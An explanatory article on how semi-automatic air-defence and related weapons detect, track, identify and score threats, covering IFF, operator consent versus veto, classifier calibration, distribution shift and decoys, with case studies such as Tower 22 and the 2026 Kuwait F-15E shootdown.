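# Threat levels, sensors and status displays in semi-automatic weapons

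## What happens between detection and firing in a semi-automatic weapon?

In air defence and related fields, a semi-automatic weapon is one whose computers carry out most of the steps between detecting an object and firing at it, while a person can still approve or stop the shot. (For rifles, the term means that the gun fires once per pull of the trigger.) Many of these systems defend against aircraft and missiles, which can arrive before a crew can work out their course by hand. Others fire at drones, anti-tank rockets, vehicles or people.

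The main kinds differ a good deal in reach and speed:

- Patriot batteries are US ground-based units that shoot at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Each has a command station, a radar and launchers. In heavy fighting its two operators work from identical displays, according to the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* (2003).
- Aegis warships are cruisers and destroyers on which one computer system links a large radar to the ship's missiles and guns.
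- Phalanx is a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles that have got past everything else.
- Vehicle protection systems sit on tanks and other armoured vehicles. They detect an incoming rocket and fire a small countermeasure at it.
- Sentry guns guard a border or a perimeter, with cameras and other sensors that pick out people or vehicles in front of the gun.
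- Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area, then dive on a target and explode. The Israeli Harpy, which homes on enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s.
- Counter-drone systems find small drones with radar, cameras and radio receivers, then jam them or shoot them down.

### One object, step by step

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second straight towards an airfield 90 kilometres away will arrive in six minutes. If the missile battery defending the airfield must fire before the aircraft comes within 30 kilometres, its crew has four minutes. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) reviews the software that helps crews in this position, and the steps below largely follow its order.

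The chain begins with detection. The radar sends out a pulse, and the software accepts the returning echo if it stands out from the background noise. One echo gives little more than a position, so the screen shows a dot at most.

When several echoes in a row fit the path of one moving object, the computer joins them into a track, a running record with a number, position, course and speed. Two radars may each hold their own track of the same aircraft, and another process fuses these into a single system track. On the screen, the dot becomes a numbered symbol, usually with a short line showing course and speed. All later steps use the track. Roux and van Vuuren warn that poor fusion can lead to poor proposals later, and they cite a finding that a badly chosen fusion method can make the combined picture worse than that of the worst single sensor.

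The system next classifies the track by type, such as aircraft, helicopter or ballistic missile, and displays an icon for that type inside the track's symbol. The symbol's border and colour separately show the track's identity, such as friendly or hostile. One source of evidence for identity is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that triggers a reply from a friendly transponder. Fighters, missile batteries and air-defence ships carry the equipment that sends the signal, as European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) explains, and military aircraft and warships carry the transponders. A missing reply does not show whether the track is friendly or hostile, because a friend's transponder may be broken or switched off.

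The system then gives the track a threat score, a number or rank for the danger it poses to the airfield. Roux and van Vuuren divide the evidence into capability and intent. Capability is what the aircraft could do, given its weapons and sensors, the size of its formation and its distance from the airfield. Intent must be inferred from behaviour, such as heading, height, speed, evasive flying or switching on a radar that guides weapons. They say judgements of intent are often very subjective. The operator typically sees the tracks listed in order of danger.

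The software proposes a weapon for each threat. It can work down the list, giving each threat the best weapon still free, or it can plan for all the threats together. Suppose launcher A has an 80 per cent chance of hitting the first aircraft and 70 per cent of hitting the second, while launcher B has a 70 per cent chance against the first and cannot reach the second. If the software works down the list, it assigns A to the first aircraft and leaves nothing that can reach the second, for an expected 0.8 hits. Planning for both aircraft together assigns B to the first and A to the second, which raises the expected number of hits to 1.4. Joint planning is harder to compute, because the general problem belongs to a class (NP-complete) for which no known method stays fast as the numbers of weapons and threats grow.

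The operator then either approves the engagement or lets it proceed. When the missile launches, the display updates the target's engagement stage. US symbol rules provide a bar beside the target's symbol to show this stage and the assigned weapon.

The last step is to assess whether the target was destroyed. If it survives, the chain returns to the choice of weapon. Assessment is difficult even with months to do it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scud missiles, then cut the claim to 24 warheads, the Los Angeles Times reported. The physicist Theodore Postol studied video of 28 of the engagements and found no destroyed warheads. A crew that makes such a mistake during an attack either fires another missile at wreckage or stops engaging a live warhead.

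### Identity categories and their symbols

The US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) lists six identities, plus "pending" for tracks that nobody has yet evaluated. A symbol's border shape and colour both show the identity, so that the symbols still work on a single-colour screen.

| Label | Meaning | Colour | Border for a ground unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | The track has not yet gone through identification | Yellow | Four-lobed, dotted |
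| Unknown | Evaluation has taken place and produced no identity | Yellow | Four-lobed |
| Assumed friend | Characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend | Cyan | Rectangle, dotted |
| Friend | The track belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group | Cyan | Rectangle |
| Neutral | The track neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green | Square |
| Suspect | Characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality make it potentially hostile | Red | Diamond, dotted |
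| Hostile | Characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat | Red | Diamond |

The border of an aircraft symbol is open at the bottom, so a hostile aircraft appears under a red peak and a friendly one under a cyan dome.

Seven labels share four colours, so an operator who goes by colour alone cannot tell "potentially hostile" from "hostile". Only the dotted outline separates them. Displays may also fill civilian objects with purple, but suspect and hostile ones stay red. An airliner labelled suspect therefore loses its civilian colour when a reminder would be most useful, though the icon inside the border may still show a civil aircraft.

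Colours also vary between displays. An Army colour scheme that eMilSpec reproduces has green for friendly units and cyan for neutral ones, the reverse of the joint standard. The Naval Surface Warfare Center, Dahlgren Division wrote separate guidance on fitting the joint symbols to ships' screens. The Patriot displays of 2003 had icons only for friend, foe and unknown, according to the newspaper's description. SAI Global's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-2525 Revision D* (2014), lists the 2014 standard as superseded. The table is therefore a guide to the usual scheme, and a particular weapon's console may look different.

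Under the joint standard, the label "hostile" does not necessarily give clearance to engage. In the scheme Roux and van Vuuren describe, however, the threat-scoring software receives only tracks already labelled hostile or unknown, and the operator has permission to act against any of them. A wrong label does far more damage there, because no one makes a separate decision on permission before the weapon is fired.

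### Three things that people call a "level" or a "status"

The threat score applies to one track, while an alert state applies to a whole force or area. US air-defence warnings, for instance, run from white (attack unlikely) through yellow (attack probable) to red (attack imminent or under way). The machine state describes the weapon's mode, readiness, sensor alignment, faults and the age of its data.

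Each can change alone. Say the approaching aircraft scores 40 out of 100, the warning is yellow and the battery is working normally.

- The aircraft descends and speeds up, and its score rises to 75. The warning is still yellow and the battery still works normally.
- Headquarters hears of missile launches 300 kilometres away and raises the warning to red. The aircraft has done nothing new, so its score stays at 75, and the battery is as healthy as before.
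- A launcher loses its data link. The machine state is now degraded, while the score and the warning stay where they were.

The shared words and colours can cause confusion. "Red" can describe a hostile track or a warning to an entire region, and "yellow" can mean an unidentified aircraft or a probable attack. Technical papers also use "level 0" to "level 4" for stages of data processing, not degrees of danger.

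Machine state is also the hardest of the three to reduce to one lamp. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US directive on such weapons, defines an operating state as a variable or a vector. A vector, which holds several values, better describes a battery with a working radar and a broken launcher. A single symbol can also hide the fact that information is missing. In the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-2525C*, the 2008 edition of its symbol rules, the mark for "fully capable" equipment also covers equipment whose condition is unknown, so a reader can't tell from the mark alone whether the equipment works. This mark describes equipment on a map and is not a weapon's own fault light.

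### Consent and veto

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own, but an operator can step in and end the engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches these categories to the common phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", respectively.

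If the operator does not respond, for example because they are distracted or the radio link is dead, a weapon that requires consent does not fire, but one that fires unless vetoed does.

The time available often determines whether a weapon asks for approval or fires automatically. Four minutes are enough to ask a crew for approval. A rocket launched 150 metres from a tank at 300 metres per second arrives in half a second, too fast for anyone to read and answer a prompt. A person can only switch the protection system on or off beforehand. Roux and van Vuuren found a similar split in air defence. Ships' systems, which often protect only the ship itself against incoming missiles, frequently run fully automatically, while the software in a ground battery that guards several scattered places advises an operator. US policy allows for automatic firing under supervision. Operator-supervised weapons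 need no special approval from senior officials if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack and fire only at objects, not people.

A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if the machine finds, tracks and identifies the target, brings it to the operator's attention, ranks it and times the shot, while the operator approves the attack. Everything the operator knows about the target may come from the machine.

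An operator's approval can also become outdated before the weapon fires. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the original approval covers each tank the drones now select. A 2026 White House memorandum ordered a review of the directive, so the definitions may change.

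The same drone can evidently run under either arrangement. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. An operator has to know which arrangement is in use, so the directive requires an interface that makes clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will carry out.

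### False alarms and misses

Two errors can come out of the chain. A false alarm is a shot, or a decision to shoot, at something that is not an attacker: a friendly jet, an airliner, a flock of birds. A miss is a failure to fire at a real attacker. (A missile that flies past its target is a different kind of failure.)

With the same sensors and software, a crew that fires at fewer airliners will usually miss more attackers, and vice versa. Suppose four of 100 tracks are attackers, and the crew fires at any track that scores above a set threshold. At a threshold of 60, it fires at all four attackers and three airliners. At 80, it fires at no airliners but misses one attacker. No threshold eliminates both errors, because that requires better evidence, which moves the scores of airliners and attackers further apart.

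If an operator freezes, a weapon that needs consent will not fire even when the target is real (a miss), while a weapon under veto will fire even when it is not (a false alarm). Which arrangement is safer depends on what is in the sky and what is behind the weapon if it does not fire.

The US policy directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It has no equivalent term for letting an attacker through, but it does address that problem, because its definition of failure rules out minimising risk by never firing.

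The risk of delay got more attention in 2026, at least in procurement. In a September memorandum on counter-drone systems, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh that risk alongside the risk of using the systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memorandum speeds up approvals for supplying these weapons to soldiers but does not change the rules on when to fire them.

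## How does a radar track get the label friend, unknown or missile?

A radar measures an object's position and, on many models, how fast it is approaching. A single reading doesn't identify the object, so the labels come from calculations on a series of readings and from any signals the object's own radios transmit.

### From echoes to a track

Take the aircraft from the earlier example, 90 kilometres out and closing at 250 metres per second, and a radar that sweeps the sky every four seconds. The tracking software predicts that the aircraft will be at 89,000 metres on the next sweep, and it searches a zone around that point, which engineers call a gate. An echo turns up at 88,900 metres. That reading has an error of its own, so the software moves its estimate only part of the way towards it. One of the simplest methods, the alpha-beta filter, uses two fixed fractions, α and β:

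- new distance = predicted distance + α × (measured distance − predicted distance)
- new rate of change = old rate + β × (measured distance − predicted distance) ÷ time between sweeps

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.2, the estimated distance becomes 88,950 metres and the closing speed rises from 250 to 255 metres per second. Larger fractions reduce the track's lag when the aircraft turns, but make the track less smooth because it also follows measurement errors more closely.

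The software also needs a rule for starting a track, such as three echoes within five sweeps. Birds, rain and waves return echoes too, and occasionally three of them line up by chance and produce a false track. Requiring five echoes in a row would remove most false tracks, but a real attacker would then appear on the screen at least eight seconds later and two kilometres closer.

A different error can occur when two aircraft cross paths. Each one's echo can fall inside the other's gate, and if the software matches the echoes to the wrong tracks, the aircraft swap track numbers and labels. A jet that answered an IFF question a minute ago may then appear on the display with the number and colour of an unknown.

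Speed and descent rate need particular care, because the software often calculates them from changes in position. Suppose a jet is flying level, and the radar measures its height as 150 metres too high on one sweep and 150 metres too low on the next, four seconds later. The jet would appear to have dropped 300 metres, or 75 metres per second. If the same two errors came 40 seconds apart, the apparent descent would be only 7.5 metres per second. A descent rate calculated from a track only a few seconds old is therefore poor evidence of a dive.

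The later steps can't help if no track forms. On 1 March 2026, about 20 minutes after a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army's review found that radar had never detected the drone, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

### One aircraft, several radars

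Two ships watching the same aircraft will place it at slightly different spots. To judge whether their tracks belong together, correlation software compares the gap between them with the error it expects in both. If ship A is typically off by 300 metres and ship B by 400, the typical error in the gap is √(300² + 400²), or 500 metres. Say the software merges any two tracks less than three times that distance apart, which is 1,500 metres. (Real systems compare course, speed and height as well.)

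Two tracks 800 metres apart then become one. This is correct if both ships are tracking the same aircraft. If each ship is tracking a different aircraft, the merger removes one of them from the picture. A hostile drone close behind a friendly one could disappear this way.

Poor alignment has the opposite effect. If ship B's radar is one degree out in bearing, it will place an aircraft 115 kilometres away about two kilometres to one side. That gap exceeds the limit, so the shared picture shows two aircraft where there is one. If only one of the duplicates carries the IFF reply, the crew sees a friend flying beside an unknown that does not exist. Widening the limit to three kilometres would remove this duplicate, but it would also merge more aircraft that are separate.

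Ships and aircraft share tracks over data links, normally with one shared number per object, so if one unit matches a radar contact to the wrong track, the error can appear on every unit's screen.

### Sorting by speed, height and descent

With a steady track, the software can compare the object's movement with stored profiles. Rounded, typical values look like this:

| Object | Speed (metres per second) | Usual path |
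|---|---|---|
| Large bird | 10–20 | Low, irregular |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | About 50 | Low, level |
| Light aircraft | 50–70 | Low or medium height, level |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 230–270 | Very low, level |
| Airliner at cruising height | 230–260 | 10–12 kilometres up, level |
| Fighter | 200–600 | Any height, may dive |
| Anti-radar missile | 500–1,000 | Dives towards a radar |
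| Short-range ballistic missile near its target | 1,000–2,000 | Steep fall |

A ballistic missile is easy to identify because nothing else in the table falls as fast. The other profiles overlap. An attack drone moves like a light aircraft, and a cruise missile differs from an airliner only in height. A fighter in a fast descent has a profile close to that of an anti-radar missile, a weapon that homes in on the radar's transmissions.

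A rule might label a track "missile" if it is faster than 300 metres per second and descending at more than 10 degrees. A fighter returning to base at 320 metres per second on a 12-degree descent would match it. A fighter flying level at 310 metres per second could also match it, because the height errors above can create a false descent of 75 metres per second, an angle of nearly 14 degrees.

Designers could require 500 metres per second and 25 degrees instead. That rule would not mistake either fighter for a missile, but it would miss an anti-radar missile that has burnt its fuel and slowed to 450. Choosing the broad rule is understandable, because the designers may never have measured some of the enemy's missiles, and a missile that the rule misses may kill the crew. But the broad rule endangers friendly pilots, as it did in 2003 when a US Patriot battery's computer classed a British Tornado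 jet as an anti-radar missile.

Other evidence can help narrow down what an object is. Propellers and engine blades make the radar echo flicker, and a camera can add image recognition, which has its own weaknesses. Some radars don't classify objects and show the crew only a moving dot and its speed.

### IFF questions and replies

The interrogator, the device that sends the IFF question, transmits on 1,030 megahertz, and the transponder replies on 1,090. The direction of the reply gives a bearing and its delay gives a distance. From 90 kilometres away, the question and reply together take about 0.6 milliseconds, plus a fixed pause in the transponder. The software then attaches the reply to whichever track is at that spot, which is another correlation and can go wrong in the same ways.

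The question comes in several "modes", which differ in how much a reply proves.

| Mode | Main users | Content of the reply | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Military | Short codes for a mission, unit or aircraft | Weak, since an enemy can copy them |
| 3/A | Civil and military | Four-digit code that air traffic control assigns | Useful with a flight plan, but easy to copy |
| C | Civil and military | Height from air pressure | Gives no identity |
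| S | Mostly civil | The aircraft's own address, with other data | Names an aircraft, without encryption |
| 4 | Military, older | Encrypted reply | Strong evidence of a friend while the keys stay secret |
| 5 | US and NATO forces | Encrypted reply tied to the time of day, with position as an option | Stronger, because a recording replayed later fails |

Friendly aircraft can also identify themselves without being asked, by regularly broadcasting their identity and position over a military data link such as Link 16. The receiving computer then looks for a radar track at the reported position. If an aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second, a 12-second-old report places it three kilometres behind its true position, unless the software adjusts for the aircraft's movement since then.

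A valid encrypted reply is good evidence of a friend, since an enemy without the key can't produce one. The lack of a valid reply is far more ambiguous. The pilot may have switched the transponder off to avoid giving away the aircraft's position, or loaded yesterday's key. In a steep turn, the aircraft's body can block its antenna. Replies from two jets close together can overlap and become unreadable. An ally's aircraft may lack the right equipment, and an airliner has no military mode to reply in. The problem may also be on the side sending the query. IFF trouble was among the problems aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) lists failed equipment and rushed training among the causes.

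An aircraft that fails to reply may still be friendly. Suppose an area contains 1,000 military aircraft, of which 990 are friendly and 10 are hostile. If 5 per cent of the friendly aircraft fail to reply and no hostile aircraft can give a valid reply, the silent group contains about 50 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones. Failing to reply therefore raises the chance that an aircraft is hostile from 1 per cent to 17 per cent, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to justify shooting.

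If the interrogator breaks down, no reply gets through and all 1,000 aircraft appear silent. The chance that any one of them is hostile stays at 1 per cent. On the screen, each may look the same as a silent aircraft did before the breakdown.

"Unknown" fits this evidence because "suspect" and "hostile" require positive signs, such as threatening behaviour. Fighter pilots learn much the same rule. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force pilot said that pilots first question the other aircraft and, if no friendly identification comes back, fly close enough to identify it by eye. He said even a switched-off transponder is "not a basis to engage" without some sign of hostile intent.

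The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile depends on the mix of aircraft and on how often friendly transponders fail, and a crew can't learn either from a missing reply. If half of the 1,000 aircraft were hostile, the silent group would contain 25 friends and 500 enemies, and a crew that treated silence as hostile would be right 95 times in 100.

### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

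The mix of tracks matters just as much for a "missile" label. The table gives results for a hypothetical classifier that catches 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other tracks. Both cases have 1,000 tracks, with 10 missiles in the first and 100 in the second.

| | 10 missiles | 100 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles flagged | 9.9 | 99 |
| Harmless tracks flagged | 9.9 | 9 |
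| Chance that a "missile" label is right | 50% | 92% |
| Missiles not flagged | 0.1 | 1 |

The classifier is identical in both columns. With 10 missiles, the 990 harmless tracks are so numerous that 1 per cent of them equals nearly all the missiles. In general, if *p* is the share of tracks that are missiles, *c* the share of missiles caught and *w* the share of harmless tracks wrongly flagged:

chance that the label is right = (*p* × *c*) ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*)

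The designers would have to cut the share of harmless tracks wrongly labeled as missiles from one in 100 to about one in 10,000 for the missile label to be right 99 times in 100 when only 10 missiles are present.

This also undermines any confidence figure on the display. Suppose the designers test the classifier on 500 missiles and 500 aircraft, and 99 per cent of its "missile" labels are correct, so the console shows "99 per cent" with each one. The figure is well calibrated for the test, meaning that stated confidence matches accuracy. Over an airfield with 10 missiles in 1,000 tracks, only half of the "missile" labels shown with that figure are correct.

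A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Passing the flagged tracks through another test with the same error rates would leave about 9.8 missiles and 0.1 harmless tracks, so about 99 per cent of the tracks flagged twice would be missiles. Real checks are seldom independent. A second radar that measures the same fast, descending jet and applies the same broad rule will flag it again. IFF is closer to independent because it relies on the transponder rather than the flight path, although its own failures limit how much it helps.

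Crews rarely know what share of tracks are missiles, and that share can change within minutes. They should trust a "missile" label more during a barrage than an hour before it, and less again once the barrage ends, but the label looks the same on the screen throughout.

### Tower 22: an attacker that nobody assessed

On 28 January 2024 a drone struck Tower 22, a small US outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, quoted two unnamed officials. Their preliminary explanation was that US forces may have mistaken the attacking drone for a US drone returning to the base at the time, and so did not try to shoot it down.

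The Army's investigation came to a different conclusion, judging by a Washington Post account in Stars and Stripes (2025). At 5:30 a.m. the crew in the operations centre was watching the US drone finish its flight. A minute later the screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew kept watching the friendly drone and kept a powerful camera on it, and the explosion came at 5:35. Investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". It seems the system correctly labelled the object unknown, but nobody followed it up.

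The crew, however, told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. One of the objects they took for birds may have been the drone. The Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report, so the published evidence doesn't settle the point.

The radars gave little help because they did not classify objects as drones. But the crew had an intelligence report, issued about 90 minutes before the strike, warning that militias were discussing an attack on US forces in the area. The share of dangerous objects among the unknowns, as used in the calculation above, had probably risen, so each unknown deserved a closer look than on an ordinary night.

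Even a correct assessment might not have stopped the drone. Tower 22 had only electronic systems for disabling or diverting drones, and Army Central, the regional headquarters, had turned down requests for a better radar and a weapon that could shoot drones down. But the crew did lose about four minutes in which they could have sent people to the bunkers. Investigators also cited exhaustion, poor training and confusion over who could give orders. The Army later cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight.

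### Kuwait: three friendly jets

The opposite error occurred over Kuwait two years later. At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down there. All six crew members ejected and survived. The same day, CENTCOM, the US military headquarters for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It said the cause was under investigation.

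Officials have published few further findings. The 5 October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) repeats the attribution to friendly fire but gives no cause for it. In late September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) also found that public information had not fully explained the misidentification.

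Neither government said which unit had fired, as Jennings (2026) pointed out in *Iran conflict 2026*, though "air defences" may suggest a missile battery. Press reports point to a piloted fighter. The Wall Street Journal cited three people familiar with initial reports, who said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles. TWZ could not confirm this, but in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) it considered the damage to one jet and the survival of all the crews consistent with small missiles fired from behind. Sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. A video described in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* appears to show an engagement within visual range, but nobody has authenticated it.

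If those reports are right, it is harder to explain why IFF did not prevent the incident, since both types of aircraft carry the equipment. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) treats the Kuwaiti pilot's failure to identify the F-15Es as the most important unexplained part of the story. It is not clear whether the American transponders were on. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kuwaiti forces were on edge after the deaths at Port Shuaiba the day before. A force that has just failed to stop an attack may well become quicker to fire, but no published finding shows that this happened here.

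New Lines Magazine connected the shootdown with the dangers of AI and asked whether all three jets had failed to reply, or whether a crew, its software or both had failed to recognise the replies. A pilot firing at close range may have trusted a wrong label from a ground controller or a data link, or may have misjudged the aircraft by eye with no machine involved. Until investigators publish a cause, the Kuwait shootdown can't count as evidence for or against automation.

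## How do unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception defeat target recognition?

People can write rules about speed and descent angle, but not a rule that picks out a tank in a photograph, so most current systems use a neural network for images. This is a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers run it on labelled pictures ("tank", "truck", "drone") and adjust the numbers slightly after each mistake. The pictures may come from an ordinary camera, a thermal camera or an imaging radar, which forms an image of the ground from a moving aircraft. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, divides the work into finding possible targets in a large image and then classifying each one.

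### Where the confidence figure comes from

A typical classifier calculates one score per class. Suppose a network with three classes gives a vehicle 5 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. A function called softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

- tank: 148.4 ÷ 158.5 = 93.6 per cent
- truck: 7.4 ÷ 158.5 = 4.7 per cent
- bus: 2.7 ÷ 158.5 = 1.7 per cent

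These percentages depend only on the gaps between the scores. An object that barely resembles any of the three classes, with scores of 1, −2 and −3, also gets 93.6 per cent for tank. Because the percentages must add up to 100, the classifier has to divide them among tank, truck and bus even when the object is a fishing boat. Some detectors score each class separately and can give every class a low figure, but those figures also depend on the training pictures. Either kind of figure can be treated as the probability of being right only if someone has checked it against results in the same conditions.

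To make that check, engineers compare confidence with accuracy. If the screen shows 100 detections at 90 per cent confidence and 60 of them are correct, the calibration error for that group is 30 percentage points. For a whole system, they sort the detections into groups by confidence and take a weighted average:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of detections × gap between confidence and accuracy)

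Suppose the same system also shows 300 detections at 60 per cent confidence, of which 165 (55 per cent) are correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of detections, is ¼ × 30 + ¾ × 5, or about 11 points. That average looks tolerable even though the labels a crew is most likely to act on are off by 30 points.

A common fix divides every score by the same constant before the softmax step. Dividing by 2 would lower the tank's 93.6 per cent to about 74. The label would still be "tank", and the constant suits only conditions like those in which the engineers measured it. Researchers often leave calibration for later. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which presents a radar recognition model and tests it on twelve benchmarks, states that it addresses calibration only indirectly.

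The best-known military figure comes from a 2021 talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, he described an experimental recogniser that was right about 25 per cent of the time at a stated confidence of 90 per cent, a calibration error of 65 points. The program had learned to find a surface-to-surface missile from one sensor angle, and it failed when the angle changed. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. This is a general's summary rather than a test report, but later experiments have produced falls of a similar size.

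### New ground, new angles, new cameras

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the pictures used to train a system and the pictures it receives in use. For drones and ground robots that look for landmines, *SULAND v2* (2026) lists soil, vegetation, light, shadow, camera viewpoint, slope and season among the causes.

Several evaluations from late 2026 measured how much unfamiliar conditions and deception impair target recognition. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested networks on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested drone detectors across different collections of thermal video. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO, in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested a detector on photographs of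 camouflaged military vehicles.

| What changed | Measure | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground around the vehicle, on radar | Accuracy | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Radar's downward viewing angle, by 15, 30 or 45 degrees | Accuracy | 83–89% | 58%, 39%, 26% |
| Source of the thermal video | Average precision, 0 to 1 | 0.747 | 0.010 |
| Camouflage on the vehicle, in photographs | Average precision, 0 to 100 | 86.6 | 56.8 |

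Average precision is a combined score for finding objects and avoiding false alarms. The two teams that used it had different rules for how closely the detector's box must fit the object, so their scores are not comparable.

The networks did poorly on new ground partly because they had learned to recognise the old ground. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in each image and trained a network on the rest. On an older set of ten military vehicles, it still named the right one 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 10 per cent. On the 40 civilian types, a network using only the background was right 76 per cent of the time on familiar ground and 7 per cent on new ground. Hiding the background raised accuracy on new ground from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the fall in accuracy remained. Extra radar training did not solve the problem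 either, as a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images scored 16.8 per cent on new ground.

Gaps in the training images can also cause a network to mistake one vehicle for another. A further experiment used training images of 30 vehicle types at 15 and 60 degrees, but of ten other types only at 15. When tested at 60 degrees, the network identified the ten correctly only 9 per cent of the time and labelled about 90 per cent of their images as one of the other 30. When none of the 40 types had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22 per cent, which suggests that the first network had learned to associate 60-degree images with those 30 types. It identified those types correctly 69 per cent of the time, so an operator might well have trusted it at that angle.

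Shaya calls such errors confident misidentifications, but the study measured accuracy, not the network's confidence, and the network had no "unknown" label to choose. The study is also a single-author preprint. Still, official results from other networks for the same change of ground range from 12.9 to 33.6 per cent, so the low score is not unique to this experiment.

The thermal result of 0.010 is one of the lowest in its study. The detector had trained on mostly ground-based grey video and then ran on false-colour video of one drone filmed from another. It missed 99.9 per cent of the drones, and 98 per cent of its detections were false. Yet the same detector scored 0.732 on a third collection, better than a detector that had trained on that collection. New conditions don't always lower a detector's score, and it is hard to predict which ones will.

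Even on its home collection, this detector missed 54 per cent of the drones. It missed 12 per cent against water, 22 per cent against sky and 68 per cent in urban scenes. Drones about as warm as their surroundings were particularly hard to find. A smaller detector missed only 42 per cent, but 37 per cent of its detections were false, compared with 3 per cent for the larger one. Some of the false detections were aircraft, and others were characters the camera had printed on the picture. These rates are for single frames, and tracking software can compensate for some missed detections, so a 54 per cent miss rate does not mean that 54 per cent of drones would get through.

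The vehicles in the camouflage photographs were mostly in plain view at close range, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart. Branches lowered the score to 54, and netting to 60. With multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, the score was still 75, probably because the vehicle's outline remains visible. The test set had only 303 camouflaged images of seven vehicle types.

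### Decoys and false signals

Camouflage is partly deception, and an opponent can go much further by falsifying measurements such as speed or heading, which can change a track's threat score.

Some deceptions raise the score of something harmless. A cheap decoy may return the radar echo of a much larger weapon, and a transmitter that sends back false echoes can put tracks on the screen where there is no object. Others lower the score of a real attacker. A hostile aircraft that copies an airliner's transponder code may pass for civilian traffic, and a pattern on a vehicle may stop a camera system from detecting it.

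Decoys cause false alarms, and responding to them can leave a weapon unable to stop later attackers. For example, if a battery with 16 missiles fires one at each of four attackers and 12 convincing decoys, it has none left for the next attacker.

Chaff, one of the older decoys, is a cloud of thin metal-coated strips that reflects radar. Ships fire it to draw homing missiles away. It seems to have helped the US battleship Missouri off Kuwait on 25 February 1991, when Iraq launched Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the ship. Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* credits chaff and flares with confusing the guidance of one missile, which crossed close behind the ship before the British destroyer Gloucester shot it down.

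### USS Jarrett fires at the Missouri's chaff

That same day, the frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx gun fired at chaff from the Missouri, two to three miles away. The gun was in automatic mode, so nobody had to approve a shot. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, it "malfunctioned and fired a quick burst at the chaff". The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through thin metal and a guest cabin, the others left dents, and nobody was hurt.

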